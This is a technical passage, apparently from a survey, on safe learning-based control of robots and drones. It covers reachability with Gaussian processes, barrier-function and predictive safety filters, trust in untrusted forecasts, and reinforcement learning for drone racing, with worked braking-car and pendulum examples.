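*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) applied the idea to Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats control as a game against the worst disturbance. The method was meant to let a drone learn by reinforcement learning without crashing. A cautious bound would leave the drone too little room to learn, so the method learned the bound from data. Because a learned bound might be wrong, it also checked the learned model against new measurements in real time. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) combined the learning and the check in one theory and reported new flight tests.

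The model describes only vertical flight. The state is the drone's height and vertical speed, and the action is its thrust. An unknown term d(x) stands for every force that the model omits. The drone has to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. At each state, the game lets the disturbance d(x) take any value within the Gaussian process's 95 per cent interval. Solving the game gives a safe set and a safety controller for its boundary. Inside the set, the learning algorithm may choose any action.

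The first test used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² and a learning controller whose adjustable parameters all started at zero. The drone was supposed to alternate between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. At first, the learning controller let it fall. Near the floor the safety controller applied full thrust, and the drone hovered just above the ground as control switched back and forth between the two. After about 40 seconds the learning controller got the drone to climb, and after about 60 seconds the drone was roughly following the target heights.

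In the second test, the drone learned its bound as well. After 10 seconds of flight, the computer fitted a Gaussian process to the data and spent about 2 seconds computing a new safe set. This set was too large because 10 seconds of data had produced a bound that was too narrow. The check detected the problem and repeatedly kept the drone away from the ground. A new bound based on 20 seconds of data gave a set between the first two in size, and the check did not intervene again.

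### Withdrawing trust from a learned bound

The check is needed because a reachability computation takes seconds or minutes, and a wrong bound can cause a crash before it finishes. Between these computations, the drone keeps updating its estimate of the disturbance, which is quick. It then computes the probability, given all measurements so far, that the disturbance at its present state lies within the bound used for the current safe set. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safety controller takes over, even when the drone is well inside the set.

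Suppose the bound runs from −1.96 to +1.96 standard deviations, which gives the initial 95 per cent. New measurements then raise the best estimate by 1.5 standard deviations and leave the spread unchanged, so the probability that the disturbance lies within the old bound falls to 68 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the drone would already have retreated, even if every measurement had fallen within the bound.

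Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the check with a fan. A lighter drone flew slowly up and down with a bound of ±2 m/s², more than enough to cover the model's normal error. After 45 seconds they switched on a fan on the floor that blew at the drone, more strongly the lower it flew. With the check off, the drone hit the ground several times. With the check on, the drone detected the discrepancy on the way down, climbed, and avoided the disturbed region for the rest of the flight.

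This is good evidence for the check, but the theory does not cover the test because it assumes that the disturbance depends only on the state, and switching on a fan changes the disturbance at a given state. The fan's effect also increased gradually towards the floor, which gave some warning. A sudden downdraught at full strength might have left too little time to climb. The retreat used a safety controller computed from the bound that the check had just rejected. This worked because climbing was the right response to both the expected and the unexpected disturbance.

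The 95 per cent guarantee also applies to each state separately, so the probability that the bound is right at every state on the drone's path can be much lower. Fisac and colleagues describe a stronger check of whether the bound holds along the whole boundary of some safe set around the drone. But the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points on such a boundary, so in their experiments they checked the bound just at the drone's current state. They call this version a useful heuristic, since it doesn't ensure safety over the whole flight.

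### Exploring to enlarge a certified region

The drone in these tests learned about whatever states it reached during its task, whereas a related line of work chooses experiments to be informative. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned a quadrotor's controller with SafeOpt, an algorithm that fits a Gaussian process to the measured performance of each setting and tries a new setting only if it is very likely to perform above a safe minimum.

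*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for estimating a controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which the controller brings the machine back to rest at its target. An estimate from an imperfect model can include states from which the real machine would fail. The algorithm therefore starts with a smaller estimate and expands it with measurements, keeping it inside the true region.

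*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) let the controller improve at the same time. The method needs a Lyapunov function v(x), an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. It goes through the following steps:

1. Find the largest level c such that, from every state with v(x) ≤ c away from the target, v falls at the next tick for every next state that the Gaussian process considers plausible. These states form the certified region.
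2. List the pairs of state and action inside the region for which every plausible next state is still inside it.
3. Try pairs from the list about which the model is uncertain, and measure what happens.
4. Update the Gaussian process. Its intervals are now narrower, so a larger c may pass the test, possibly with a better controller. Repeat.

If exploration reaches the edge of the region, the current controller takes over as a backup. The method trained a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum, and the pendulum never fell during training. Because the method checks the condition in step 1 on a grid of states, its computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does in reachability. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt, 2017) used barrier functions instead of a Lyapunov function to expand a certified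 region for a simulated quadrotor.

### What a safe learner cannot find out

A safe learner can approach the edge of the true safe set but usually cannot reach it. Suppose a machine can hold its position against a disturbance of up to 3, and the real disturbance at position x is 0.5x. The machine can then hold any position up to x = 6. The learner starts with only the information that the disturbance is zero at x = 0 and rises by at most 1 per unit of distance, so at first it can certify positions only up to 3. It goes there, measures a disturbance of 1.5, and certifies positions up to 4.5. Measuring again at 4.5 extends the range to 5.25, and each further step gains half as much as the one before.

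With perfect measurements, the certified range would approach 6. If an uncertainty of 0.3 remains in each measurement, the range stops at 5.4. Certifying the last tenth of the usable range would require information that the learner can get only by going there. The certification also depends on the assumption about the slope. If the disturbance jumped to 4 at x = 4, as it might where a drone enters a jet of air, the certified move from 3 to 4.5 would end in failure.

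Safety measures can also slow down learning of the task. In the first test by Fisac and colleagues, the safety controller kept taking over from the learning controller when the drone was near the floor. The learning algorithm was on-policy, meaning it learned from the results of its own actions, so it had nothing to learn from while the safety controller was flying.

Cautious actions are less informative. Suppose an action u moves a machine by θu, where θ is unknown, and a disturbance adds at most 0.5 in either direction. One measurement narrows θ to a range of width 1/|u|, which is 0.5 for an action of 2 and 2 for an action of 0.5. A controller that takes small actions because θ is uncertain will therefore take longer to reduce that uncertainty. This bound involves no probability. As long as the disturbance limit holds, each measurement permanently rules out some values of θ, and a predictive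 controller can use the remaining range in its constraints.

Dual control means choosing actions partly for the information they yield. *Planning to Learn* (2026) applies this idea to robust adaptive control, with a method that runs in real time on a graphics processor and guarantees future learning. A planner guaranteed a narrower range of θ a few ticks from now does not have to keep its current margin for its whole plan.

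### Control straight from recorded trajectories

The methods above learn a model, or a correction to one, and then design a controller from it. Direct data-driven control computes actions from recordings without a model. It can still have guarantees because of Willems' lemma, which Jan Willems and colleagues published in 2005. The lemma applies to linear machines whose equations do not change over time. If the recorded actions varied enough, every motion such a machine can make over a given number of time steps is a weighted sum of pieces of the recording.

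Suppose a linear system has one state, one action and unknown coefficients. In one recorded time step, state 2 and action 1 led to state 2.1. In another, state 1 and action −1 led to state 0.3. State 4 and action −1 equal the first state-action pair plus twice the second, so the next state will be 2.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.7. A predictive controller can work the same way, searching over the weights on recorded data instead of simulating equations.

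The recording has to contain enough variety. If the machine had run under a feedback rule that always set the action to minus half the state, every weighted sum of its records would follow that rule too, so the controller could not predict what happens in state 4 with no action. Engineers can check in advance whether the recording is varied enough by computing the rank of a matrix made from the data. For a machine with n state variables and m actions, a recording that covers motions of L ticks needs at least (m + 1)(L + n) − 1 samples. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables and 4 actions, and motions of 20 ticks, that is 159 samples, or about three seconds at 50 samples a second.

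Noise makes the predictions inexact, but a bound on the noise gives a bound on the error. If each recorded next state could be off by up to 0.1, the prediction of 2.7 could be off by up to 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. Large weights amplify noise, so designers penalize them and have to tune the penalty. According to Schoellig and colleagues, predictive controllers of this kind can guarantee stability and constraint satisfaction if the planning horizon is long enough. Related methods compute a fixed feedback gain directly from the data and can guarantee stability for every machine consistent with the recording and the noise bound.

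These guarantees also depend on prior knowledge. The designer has to know how large the noise can get, and either know that the machine is linear or supply a list of nonlinear functions that can describe it. A quadrotor is close to linear only near hover, so the designer can learn little from three seconds of hovering about how it behaves in a steep turn.

### How far to trust a prediction

Learned predictions can also come with no error bound, as when a company buys electricity demand forecasts from a supplier that doesn't reveal how it makes them. In *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a controller can gain or lose by using such forecasts. They assume that the system is linear and known, and that the forecasts cover all its future disturbances but may be completely wrong. The goal is to keep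 the total of squared errors and control effort low.

They compare the controller's cost with OPT, the lowest cost possible for someone who knew every disturbance in advance. The controller's consistency is the ratio of its cost to OPT when the forecasts are exact, and its robustness is an upper limit on that ratio however bad the forecasts are. The problem includes no limits that the machine must stay within, so a controller that is robust in this sense can still drive a car off the road.

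The controller applies

u = −Kx − λ · c

where K is the gain of the standard regulator, and c is the extra correction that would be optimal if the forecasts were true. The trust parameter λ runs from 0, which ignores the forecasts, to 1, which follows them fully. Li and colleagues derive an exact formula for the extra cost above OPT. When every forecast is the same multiple r of the real disturbance, this cost is proportional to (1 − λr)². The table sets the extra cost of ignoring the forecasts to 1.

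| Forecast | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Twice the true size | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True size, wrong direction | 1 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Three times the true size, wrong direction | 1 | 6.25 | 16 |

Half trust secures three quarters of the possible gain when forecasts are exact. It also makes the controller more than twice as bad as ignoring them when they point the wrong way. For arbitrary forecasts, Li and colleagues prove that the cost ratio is at most

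1 + 2‖H‖ · min{ λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C ,  1/C + λ²S/OPT }

where H and C depend on the machine and the cost weights, ε is a weighted total of the squared forecast errors, and S is the same total for the forecasts themselves. In the first expression, more trust increases the damage from errors and reduces the loss from ignoring good advice. The second expression limits the damage however large the errors are, but the limit rises with λ².

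A controller could also trust the forecasts fully until their accumulated error passes a threshold, then ignore them. With a very small threshold, this rule is optimal for exact forecasts, and over a long run it does about as well in the worst case as any controller without forecasts. Li and colleagues still find it unsatisfying because, after the first small error, it discards even forecasts that are nearly right. Definitions based only on perfect and terrible forecasts don't capture this loss.

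Their preferred controller adjusts λ as it runs, at each tick choosing the value that would have worked best so far. Its cost ratio is at most

1 + 2‖H‖ · ε/(OPT + Cε) + a term for variation

The middle term is close to zero for good forecasts and never exceeds 2‖H‖/C, however large ε becomes. This controller did nearly as well as the best fixed λ at each level of forecast error in simulations of a robot following an unknown path and of an electric-car charging station, including one that used real charging data from November 2018. It also did well at balancing a pole on a cart, although it used a linear approximation of that nonlinear system.

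The last term grows with how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time, and Li and colleagues say their bound is not tight when this variation is large. A controller that learns λ from past data depends on the future resembling the past. If the charging station's forecasts are good on weekdays and poor at weekends, the controller will rely too heavily on them at the start of every Saturday.

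## Safety filters that correct any controller, from 2014

Li and colleagues' controller limits how much bad forecasts can worsen its performance, but it does not restrict where the machine may go. A safety filter does, but the switch used as a filter in a Simplex system acts abruptly, replacing the proposed action entirely at the edge of the recovery region. In 2014 Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada published a filter that intervenes earlier and changes the action only as much as safety requires. Their example was adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed unless it gets too close to the car in front.

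### How fast the margin may fall

The filter needs a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, so that its value works as a safety margin. One way to keep h from going negative is never to let it fall. Guerrier and colleagues call this too restrictive, and for the braking car it would mean full braking from the start, however far away the obstacle was. The control barrier function condition instead lets the margin fall at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

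dh/dt ≥ −γh

With γ = 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 m can shrink no faster than 5 m/s, and a margin of 1 m no faster than 0.5 m/s. A margin that starts at h(0) is therefore at least h(0)e^(−γt) after t seconds, a bound that shrinks but never reaches zero. The function h is a control barrier function if every state in the safe set has an available action that meets the condition.

In most machines the effect of an action is proportional to its size, so the dynamics have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The margin then changes at the rate ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), where the gradient ∇h lists how h responds to each state variable. This rate is linear in u, which makes the search for the nearest permitted action a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably:

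minimise ‖u − u_task‖²  subject to  ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x)

over the actions u that the actuators can deliver. If the proposed action u_task already meets the condition, it passes unchanged. If it falls short by an amount s, and the actuators have no limits, the answer is

u = u_task + s·q/‖q‖²,  with q = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x)

The correction points in the direction that raises the margin fastest, and is just large enough to make up the shortfall. Wabersich and colleagues list a racing drone that flies at 100 km/h as one application. The pilot steers while a filter of this type keeps the drone inside a permitted area, using only its onboard sensors and computer.

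### The filter on the braking car

For a car at speed v and distance d from an obstacle, the margin from the first section is h = d − v²/(2a), where a is the braking capability that the designer assumes. While the car brakes at b, the distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed falls at the rate b, so

dh/dt = v(b/a − 1)

Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for b gives the least braking the filter will accept:

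b ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

The margin h has to include the speed as well as the distance. If h were the distance alone, its rate of change would be −v, so the braking b would not appear in the condition and the filter could not enforce the condition by changing b.

The table shows the result for a car 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, with γ = 0.5 per second.

| Assumed capability a | Margin h | Braking demanded |
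|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 10 m | 3 m/s² |
| 6 m/s² | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² |
| 8 m/s² | 35 m | 1 m/s² |

The stronger the filter assumes the brakes to be, the more gently it brakes at this distance. Suppose it assumes 8 m/s², but the road is slippery and the tyres can deliver only 3.5. The driver never touches the brake. The filter's braking command rises from 1 m/s² and passes 3.5 after 1.2 seconds, when the car is 37 m from the obstacle, travelling at 17.1 m/s, and needs 42 m to stop. The command keeps rising, past 9 m/s², but the car still brakes at only 3.5 and hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s. Full braking from 60 m would have stopped it 3 m short.

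A car that can brake at 5 m/s² would still avoid the obstacle under the same false assumption, because the filter never demands more than 4.7 m/s² in this run. The low rate spreads the braking over a long distance, leaving some braking capability unused. If the designer raises γ to 2 per second so that the filter interferes less, the filter does nothing until the car is 35 m away. The demand passes 5 m/s² about half a second later, and the car hits the obstacle at 9.6 m/s. A low rate can hide an error in the model, but designers should not rely on this, because the proof relies only on the value of a.

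### Errors the condition tolerates

Barrier filters do tolerate some error without any special design. Suppose a mistake in the model can lower dh/dt by at most e. The filter then guarantees only

dh/dt ≥ −γh − e

The right-hand side is zero when h = −e/γ, so the margin can fall to that value but no lower. Researchers call this property input-to-state safety. Suppose the filter assumes a = 8 m/s², but the car's brakes deliver up to 0.5 m/s² less than the command. At a speed of 20 m/s, e is then 1.25 m/s and the margin can drop to −2.5 m, so a designer can place the line 2.5 m before the obstacle.

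The calculation assumes that the brakes have spare capacity. When h is negative, the filter demands more braking than the assumed capability, and the slippery road in the last example could not provide it. The property is useful in practice when that spare capacity exists. Wabersich and colleagues describe an automated semi-trailer truck whose ordinary controller balanced speed against comfort and was not safe by itself. A barrier filter designed with input-to-state safety kept the truck safe even though its model left out the complicated behaviour of the braking system.

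### Robust, adaptive and learned barriers

The robust version of the filter subtracts the worst effect that the disturbance could have on the margin:

∇h·(f + gu) − (largest possible fall in h per second due to the disturbance) ≥ −γh

If the brakes can fall 0.5 m/s² short of the command, full braking is only sure to deliver 7.5 m/s², so the designer first has to replace 8 with 7.5 in the formula for h. At 60 m and 20 m/s, the filter then requires a braking command of 1.75 m/s² instead of 1. The new safe set is slightly smaller and stays invariant as long as the shortfall never exceeds 0.5 m/s².

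Too large a bound on the disturbance can stop a machine from doing anything. Wabersich and colleagues report an experiment in which a four-legged robot with a robust barrier filter stood still among obstacles because the first design overestimated the uncertainty. People then compared runs and stated which they preferred, and an algorithm used these preferences to adjust the filter's parameters. The robot then got through the obstacles safely, but parameters chosen from people's preferences do not establish a bound on the disturbance.

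The adaptive version suits errors that come from unknown constants. Let the car be on a hill of unknown slope that pulls it forward at θ, so that dv/dt = −u + θ when the filter commands braking u. The controller keeps an estimate of θ that is wrong by at most E. It subtracts a reserve from the margin and applies

∇h·(f + Fθ̂ + gu) ≥ −γ(h − E²/(2Γ)),  with  dθ̂/dt = −Γ∇h·F

Here θ̂ is the estimate, F describes how the unknown constant enters the dynamics, and Γ is the speed of adaptation. To see why this works, consider the quantity h − (θ − θ̂)²/(2Γ). Its rate of change contains the unknown error twice, once because the error affects the machine and once because the estimate moves. The update rule makes these two terms cancel, leaving the left-hand side of the condition, which the computer can evaluate. The quantity therefore stays positive if it starts positive, and so does h, which is at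 least as large.

The safe set shrinks by E²/(2Γ). With E = 0.5 and Γ = 0.05, the car loses 2.5 m of usable distance. If measurements cut the possible error E to 0.25, the loss falls to about 0.6 m. A larger Γ also reduces the loss, but it brings back the fast adaptation that destabilised the controllers of the 1980s. Unusually for a learning rule, the update rule never compares a prediction with a measurement. It raises the estimated pull on the car for as long as the car moves, which makes the filter steadily more cautious. A separate estimator has to learn the actual slope and narrow E.

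Brett Lopez, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Jonathan How proposed this form in 2020, including the separate estimator, and tested it in a simulation of the pitching motion of an aircraft with uncertain aerodynamics. Adaptive barriers can handle parameter errors of any size, as Taylor, Singletary and colleagues note in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019), but only for a restricted class of uncertainty. The designer must know the equations in which the unknown constants appear.

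Taylor and colleagues wanted a method that did not need those equations. They started from the observation that the filter uses the model only to predict one number, dh/dt. If the true dynamics differ from the model by unknown functions, the true rate is

dh/dt = (rate predicted by the model) + b(x) + a(x)·u

where a and b are unknown functions of the state (a is no longer the braking capability). A machine with four state variables and one motor has eight unknown functions in its full dynamics, four for the motion by itself and four for the effect of the motor. The filter needs only these two.

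The machine learns them over a series of runs:

1. It runs under the current controller while a computer records the states, the actions and the value of h.
2. The computer differentiates the record of h to get the true dh/dt, and fits a and b to the difference from the model's prediction, using the data from all runs so far.
3. The new filter uses the corrected rate. Its action is averaged with that of the original controller, and the weight on the new filter grows from run to run.

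The averaging makes the change gradual, because a new filter takes the machine to states that none of the data cover, and a sudden large change could be dangerous. Taylor and colleagues chose the weights by rule of thumb.

They tested the method on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing machine, with h limiting both how far and how fast it could tip. In simulation, they changed the mass and electrical parameters by up to 15 per cent without adjusting the filter to match, and the uncorrected filter did not keep the Segway inside its safe set. According to Wabersich and colleagues, the real Segway slightly exceeded the limits on tilt and tilting speed with the uncorrected filter, as expected from input-to-state safety, but stayed within them with the corrected one. On a walking robot, a similar correction reduced violations of the limits on where its feet could land.

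Step 2 is hard because differentiation amplifies sensor noise. Wabersich and colleagues show this with recordings from the Segway, where a curve that followed the measured positions closely gave nearly twice as much error in the rate of change as a smoother curve that fitted the positions worse. The learned filter also has no bound on its remaining error, so the evidence for its safety comes from the experiments. Its one stated assumption is that if the machine can stay within a set in the model, it can also stay within that set in reality. This is plausible if the actuators are as strong as they are in the model, but the car on the slippery road violates the assumption.

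### A budget for the disturbance

A robust barrier guards against a disturbance that pushes at full strength forever. Many real disturbances are strong but brief, such as a gust, a patch of ice or a pedestrian who stumbles. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, replace the limit on strength with a limit on the total. For each state they ask how much effort an adversary would need to cause a failure while a fixed fallback policy controls the machine:

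J(x) = smallest total effort, ∫ℓ(d) dt, that leads from x to failure

The function ℓ assigns a number to each disturbance d, such as its magnitude. The designer chooses a threshold D. The task controller is unrestricted while J(x) is above D, and the fallback controller takes over otherwise.

The braking car shows the difference between bounding a disturbance's total effort and bounding its strength. Suppose the fallback is full braking at 8 m/s² and the disturbance reduces the deceleration. The disturbance needs the least effort to cause a collision if it acts immediately, because speed added early carries the car furthest. At distance d from the obstacle, the car can stop from any speed up to √(16d), so at speed v this least effort is J = √(16d) − v. If the worst expected event is a patch of ice that takes away 4 m/s² for half a second, its effort is 2 m/s, and at 20 m/s the fallback has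 to start 30.25 m from the obstacle. A design based on a strength bound would have to allow for losing 4 m/s² throughout the stop, so braking would start at 50 m.

The proof is short. If the machine failed, there would be a last moment when J equaled D. The fallback would be in control from then on, and by the definition of J the adversary would need a total effort of at least D to cause the failure. A disturbance with less effort therefore cannot cause one. Only effort after that last moment counts, so harmless disturbances earlier in a long journey do not count toward D. Ice that lasts for the whole stop exceeds D, so the guarantee does not cover it.

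For machines more complicated than the car, So and colleagues approximate J with reinforcement learning. They train an adversary, penalized for every push, to attack with as little pushing as possible, and train the fallback to make attacks require more. In one simulation, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five others that moved at 0.9 m/s and might briefly swerve towards it. Worst-case filters with a small disturbance bound did not protect the robot well enough, and those with a large bound kept it from getting across. The new filter gave a better trade-off between collisions and completed crossings than any of them. On hardware, a four-legged robot had to visit four points while a small drone made random turns towards it. The new filter again did best on safety and progress, followed by a worst-case filter.

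One comparison gave the new method an advantage, because the disturbances stayed within its budget but exceeded the bounds the worst-case filters were built for. The tests with steering noise and with delayed actuators are fairer in this respect, and the new filter also performed best there. However, the proof applies to the exact J and, according to So and colleagues, does not automatically extend to the learned approximation. They also have no proof that the training converges.

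### Filters that plan ahead

To build any of these barrier filters, somebody has to find h first. Guerrier and colleagues list this as one of the method's main difficulties, along with not knowing how large the largest safe set is. A predictive safety filter avoids it by working out a rescue at every tick. It solves

minimise ‖u_task − u₀‖  over plans u₀, …, u_N₋₁

subject to

- x₀ = the present state, and xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ),
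- every planned state and action within its limits,
- x_N in the terminal set,

and applies u₀. The terminal set is a small invariant set that the designer already knows, and it can be as simple as a single state of rest. If some plan starts with the proposed action and ends in the terminal set, the action passes unchanged.

The machine must always be able to reach the terminal set, but it never has to enter it. As in Aswani and colleagues' learning controller, the filter can reuse the rest of the old plan at the next time step. Here it completes that plan with one more action inside the terminal set. The states from which the filter can find a plan therefore also form an invariant set. This set can be far larger than the terminal set, and no one has to describe it explicitly.

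Its size depends on how far ahead the filter plans. Suppose the car's terminal set is "standing still short of the obstacle" and its brakes deliver 4 m/s². A 2-second plan can stop the car only from 8 m/s or less, so the filter would hold it to that speed even on an empty road. To allow 20 m/s, the filter has to plan 5 seconds ahead, or 50 steps at ten steps a second.

Simulating a fixed backup manoeuvre, as Auto GCAS does, needs much less computing than a predictive filter, but it finds only the rescues that manoeuvre can provide, while the predictive filter searches all possible rescues. Wabersich and colleagues demonstrated a predictive filter on a miniature race car that a person steered with a joystick. The filter changed nothing during four seconds of sensible driving, then kept the car on the track when the person tried to leave it.

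Model errors are harder to handle in a predictive filter than in a barrier filter, because a predictive filter has no built-in tolerance like input-to-state safety. Designers usually compensate by tightening the limits along the planned trajectory, as in tube model predictive control. Wabersich and colleagues list the complexity of this robust design among the drawbacks of predictive filters.

### Three filters on one pendulum

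Wabersich and colleagues tested each type of filter on the pendulum from the first section, which has a weak motor and limits on angle and speed. For six seconds, the task controller applied full torque in alternating directions, which would have exceeded the limits without a filter. In the table, the shares for the barrier filter and the terminal set are calculated from the ellipses that Wabersich and colleagues give.

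| Filter | Work done in advance | Work at each tick | Share of permitted states it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | a grid of about 20,000 points, a minute on a laptop | looks up a value, switches if needed | just under 49% |
| Barrier | an ellipse with hand-picked parameters | a small quadratic program | about 19% |
| Predictive, 20 steps | an ellipse covering 23%, as terminal set | a nonlinear optimisation over 20 steps | close to 49% |

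The predictive filter needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the others. It changed the proposed actions least of all the practical filters with 20 steps and most with 2. The barrier filter's share is small because of the ellipse, not the barrier condition, which would work equally well with a larger set if someone could find a suitable formula for that set.

The reachability grid becomes impossible to compute beyond about six state variables. For larger machines, the barrier filter still takes little computation to run, but finding h gets harder. The predictive filter needs neither a grid nor a formula, but it must finish its optimisation before the next action is due. For machines with few state variables and known equations, Wang and colleagues recommend a reachability computation to get the largest safe set, or a barrier formula where the structure of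 the equations allows one. For larger machines, they prefer methods that learn the certificate.

Designers also combine these types of filter. A value function from reachability can serve as the barrier function h, which combines the largest safe set with the smooth corrections of a barrier filter. On a four-legged robot that had to place its feet on safe footholds, a predictive filter planned at a low rate and a barrier filter corrected the motion at a high rate, both using the same barrier.

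### Short sight, chatter and weak actuators

A barrier filter makes the smallest correction at each instant, even if it will need a larger one a second later. To measure the effect of this, Wabersich and colleagues computed an ideal filter that was given all the task controller's pushes on the pendulum in advance. It overrode the controller for the first 1.8 seconds, which put the pendulum in a good position, and then let every later push through. The practical filters had to intervene repeatedly, and their results were much closer to each other than to the ideal filter's. Planning ahead helps only a little if the filter has no information about the task controller's next actions. If those actions are known in advance, for instance because they follow a fixed schedule, the designer can add them to the predictive filter's objective.

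Filters that switch at the edge of the safe set, such as the standard reachability filter, are prone to chatter. Once such a filter takes over, it has to keep control for some minimum time, which was 0.01 seconds for the simplest switching filter on the pendulum. If this time is too short, the actuator jumps back and forth, and if it is too long, the task controller rarely acts. Blending the filter's action with the task controller's near the edge helps. A barrier filter largely avoids chatter because its correction grows gradually as the margin shrinks. On the pendulum, its output jumped only when the proposed action did. So and colleagues also found that their switching filter chattered and that adding a barrier condition made its interventions smoother.

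Limited actuators cause the most serious fault. A formula for h can look reasonable but require more force at some states than the motor can produce. The quadratic program then has no solution at those states, and the safety proof never applied to that h. Wang and colleagues say that control limits complicate the design of barrier functions, and Wabersich and colleagues call finding these functions systematically under such limits an open question. For the car, including the stopping distance in h solved the problem. For other machines, a designer can derive h from a reachability computation or a backup controller, both of which account for the limits from the start. As a last resort, the filter can use slack variables, as the race car's did, but these do not ensure that the machine returns to the safe set.

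### Safe but stuck

A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from ever finishing its task. For example, a robot may be driving toward a goal directly behind a round pillar. The barrier condition limits how fast the robot may approach the pillar, and the smallest correction that meets this limit slows the robot without steering it sideways. The robot therefore stops in front of the pillar and stays there. A small nudge to one side would free it in this perfectly symmetrical case, but a wide wall or a dead end can trap it permanently.

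The filter cannot find the way round because it receives only one proposal. Many learned policies produce several, such as passing on the left or on the right, each with a probability. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give the filter all of them. They centre a probability distribution on each proposed path, add the distributions together, and look for the permitted path with the highest combined probability density. If a wall blocks the most probable path, the optimisation can settle on a path near another proposal without an explicit rule for switching. The computer solves one optimisation problem per time step, however many proposals there are.

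They tested this on simulated parking with four possible spaces and fixed obstacles. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the spaces that the policy initially preferred. They compared the new filter with two others. One corrected only the most probable path, and the other corrected each of the four paths separately and then chose among the results. The table shows how many runs out of 50 reached a parking space.

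| Filter | Blocked, 10 steps | Open, 10 steps | Blocked, 20 steps | Open, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable path only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Four paths, one at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Four paths together | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

None of the filters caused a collision. The two older designs mostly failed by stopping, so a test that counted only collisions would have given them a perfect score. The new filter took about 80 milliseconds per tick on a desktop computer, compared with 237 and 351 for the filter that treated the four paths separately. The simulated car needed an action every 100 milliseconds, so the new filter had little time to spare even with a model of only four state variables.

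The absence of collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the simulated car can brake several times harder than a real one. It takes on whatever speed the controller commands at the next tick, so it can go from 3 m/s to a standstill in a tenth of a second, a deceleration of 30 m/s². With such brakes, almost any position clear of the obstacles is safe. The filter has no terminal set and does not guarantee a solution at the next tick, which a car with realistic brakes would need. Jun and Joa acknowledge the missing guarantee and name terminal sets and backup policies as the next additions.

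## Reinforcement learning under safety constraints, from 2017

A safety filter corrects an already trained policy. Reinforcement learning produces such policies by trial and error, and the errors include the failures a filter should prevent. Engineers accept these failures during training because the resulting policies can perform extremely well. The clearest measurements of this performance come from drone racing, in which small quadcopters fly through a series of gates at up to about 100 km/h.

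### What unconstrained learning gained

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced a drone called Swift against three human champions on a 75-metre lap with seven gates. Swift used only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. In eight of its ten defeats it hit a gate or the other drone.

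Swift's policy is a small neural network trained in a simulator, with rewards for getting closer to the next gate and keeping it in view. Kaufmann and colleagues then flew the real drone, measured how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulation, added these errors to the simulator and trained the policy further. This resembles the learned model corrections of the 2010s, but nobody derived a bound on the remaining error. The policy had no information about its opponent, so it flew just as hard when it was ahead, whereas human pilots with a clear lead slow down to avoid crashing.

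*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy with two predictive controllers on one track. The first, trajectory tracking, follows a time-optimal trajectory that takes hours to compute in advance. The second, contouring control, follows only a path and chooses its speed while flying. All three methods started from the same simple model of the drone. The table shows average lap times and the share of successful runs.

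| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, with variations | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The learned policy was the slowest on the simple model but the most reliable everywhere. Predictive controllers can also be reliable at lower speeds. In earlier work, trajectory tracking completed every real flight when its plans used less thrust than the motors could deliver, but its laps took 6.12 seconds.

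Song and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference. Perhaps reinforcement learning is simply a better optimiser. To check this, they trained a policy on the objective that the tracking controller uses, which is to stay close to the planned flight. The policy followed the plan less closely than the predictive controller did, and both failed in the realistic simulation. They then used one learning algorithm on two objectives. The policy that learned to follow the plan failed in the realistic simulation, while a policy that earned reward for progress through the gates got through. At each tick, this second policy received

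r = (distance to the gate before the tick) − (distance after it) − 0.01 · (rate of rotation)

plus 10 points for finishing and minus 10 for a collision. Song and colleagues conclude that learning won because it had a better objective. A tracking controller that falls behind schedule tries to catch up with a plan the drone may no longer be able to fly, and can cut a corner into a gate. A policy rewarded for progress has no schedule, so it can take whatever route is still open. Ordinary predictive controllers cannot use this reward because it isn't smooth enough for their solvers.

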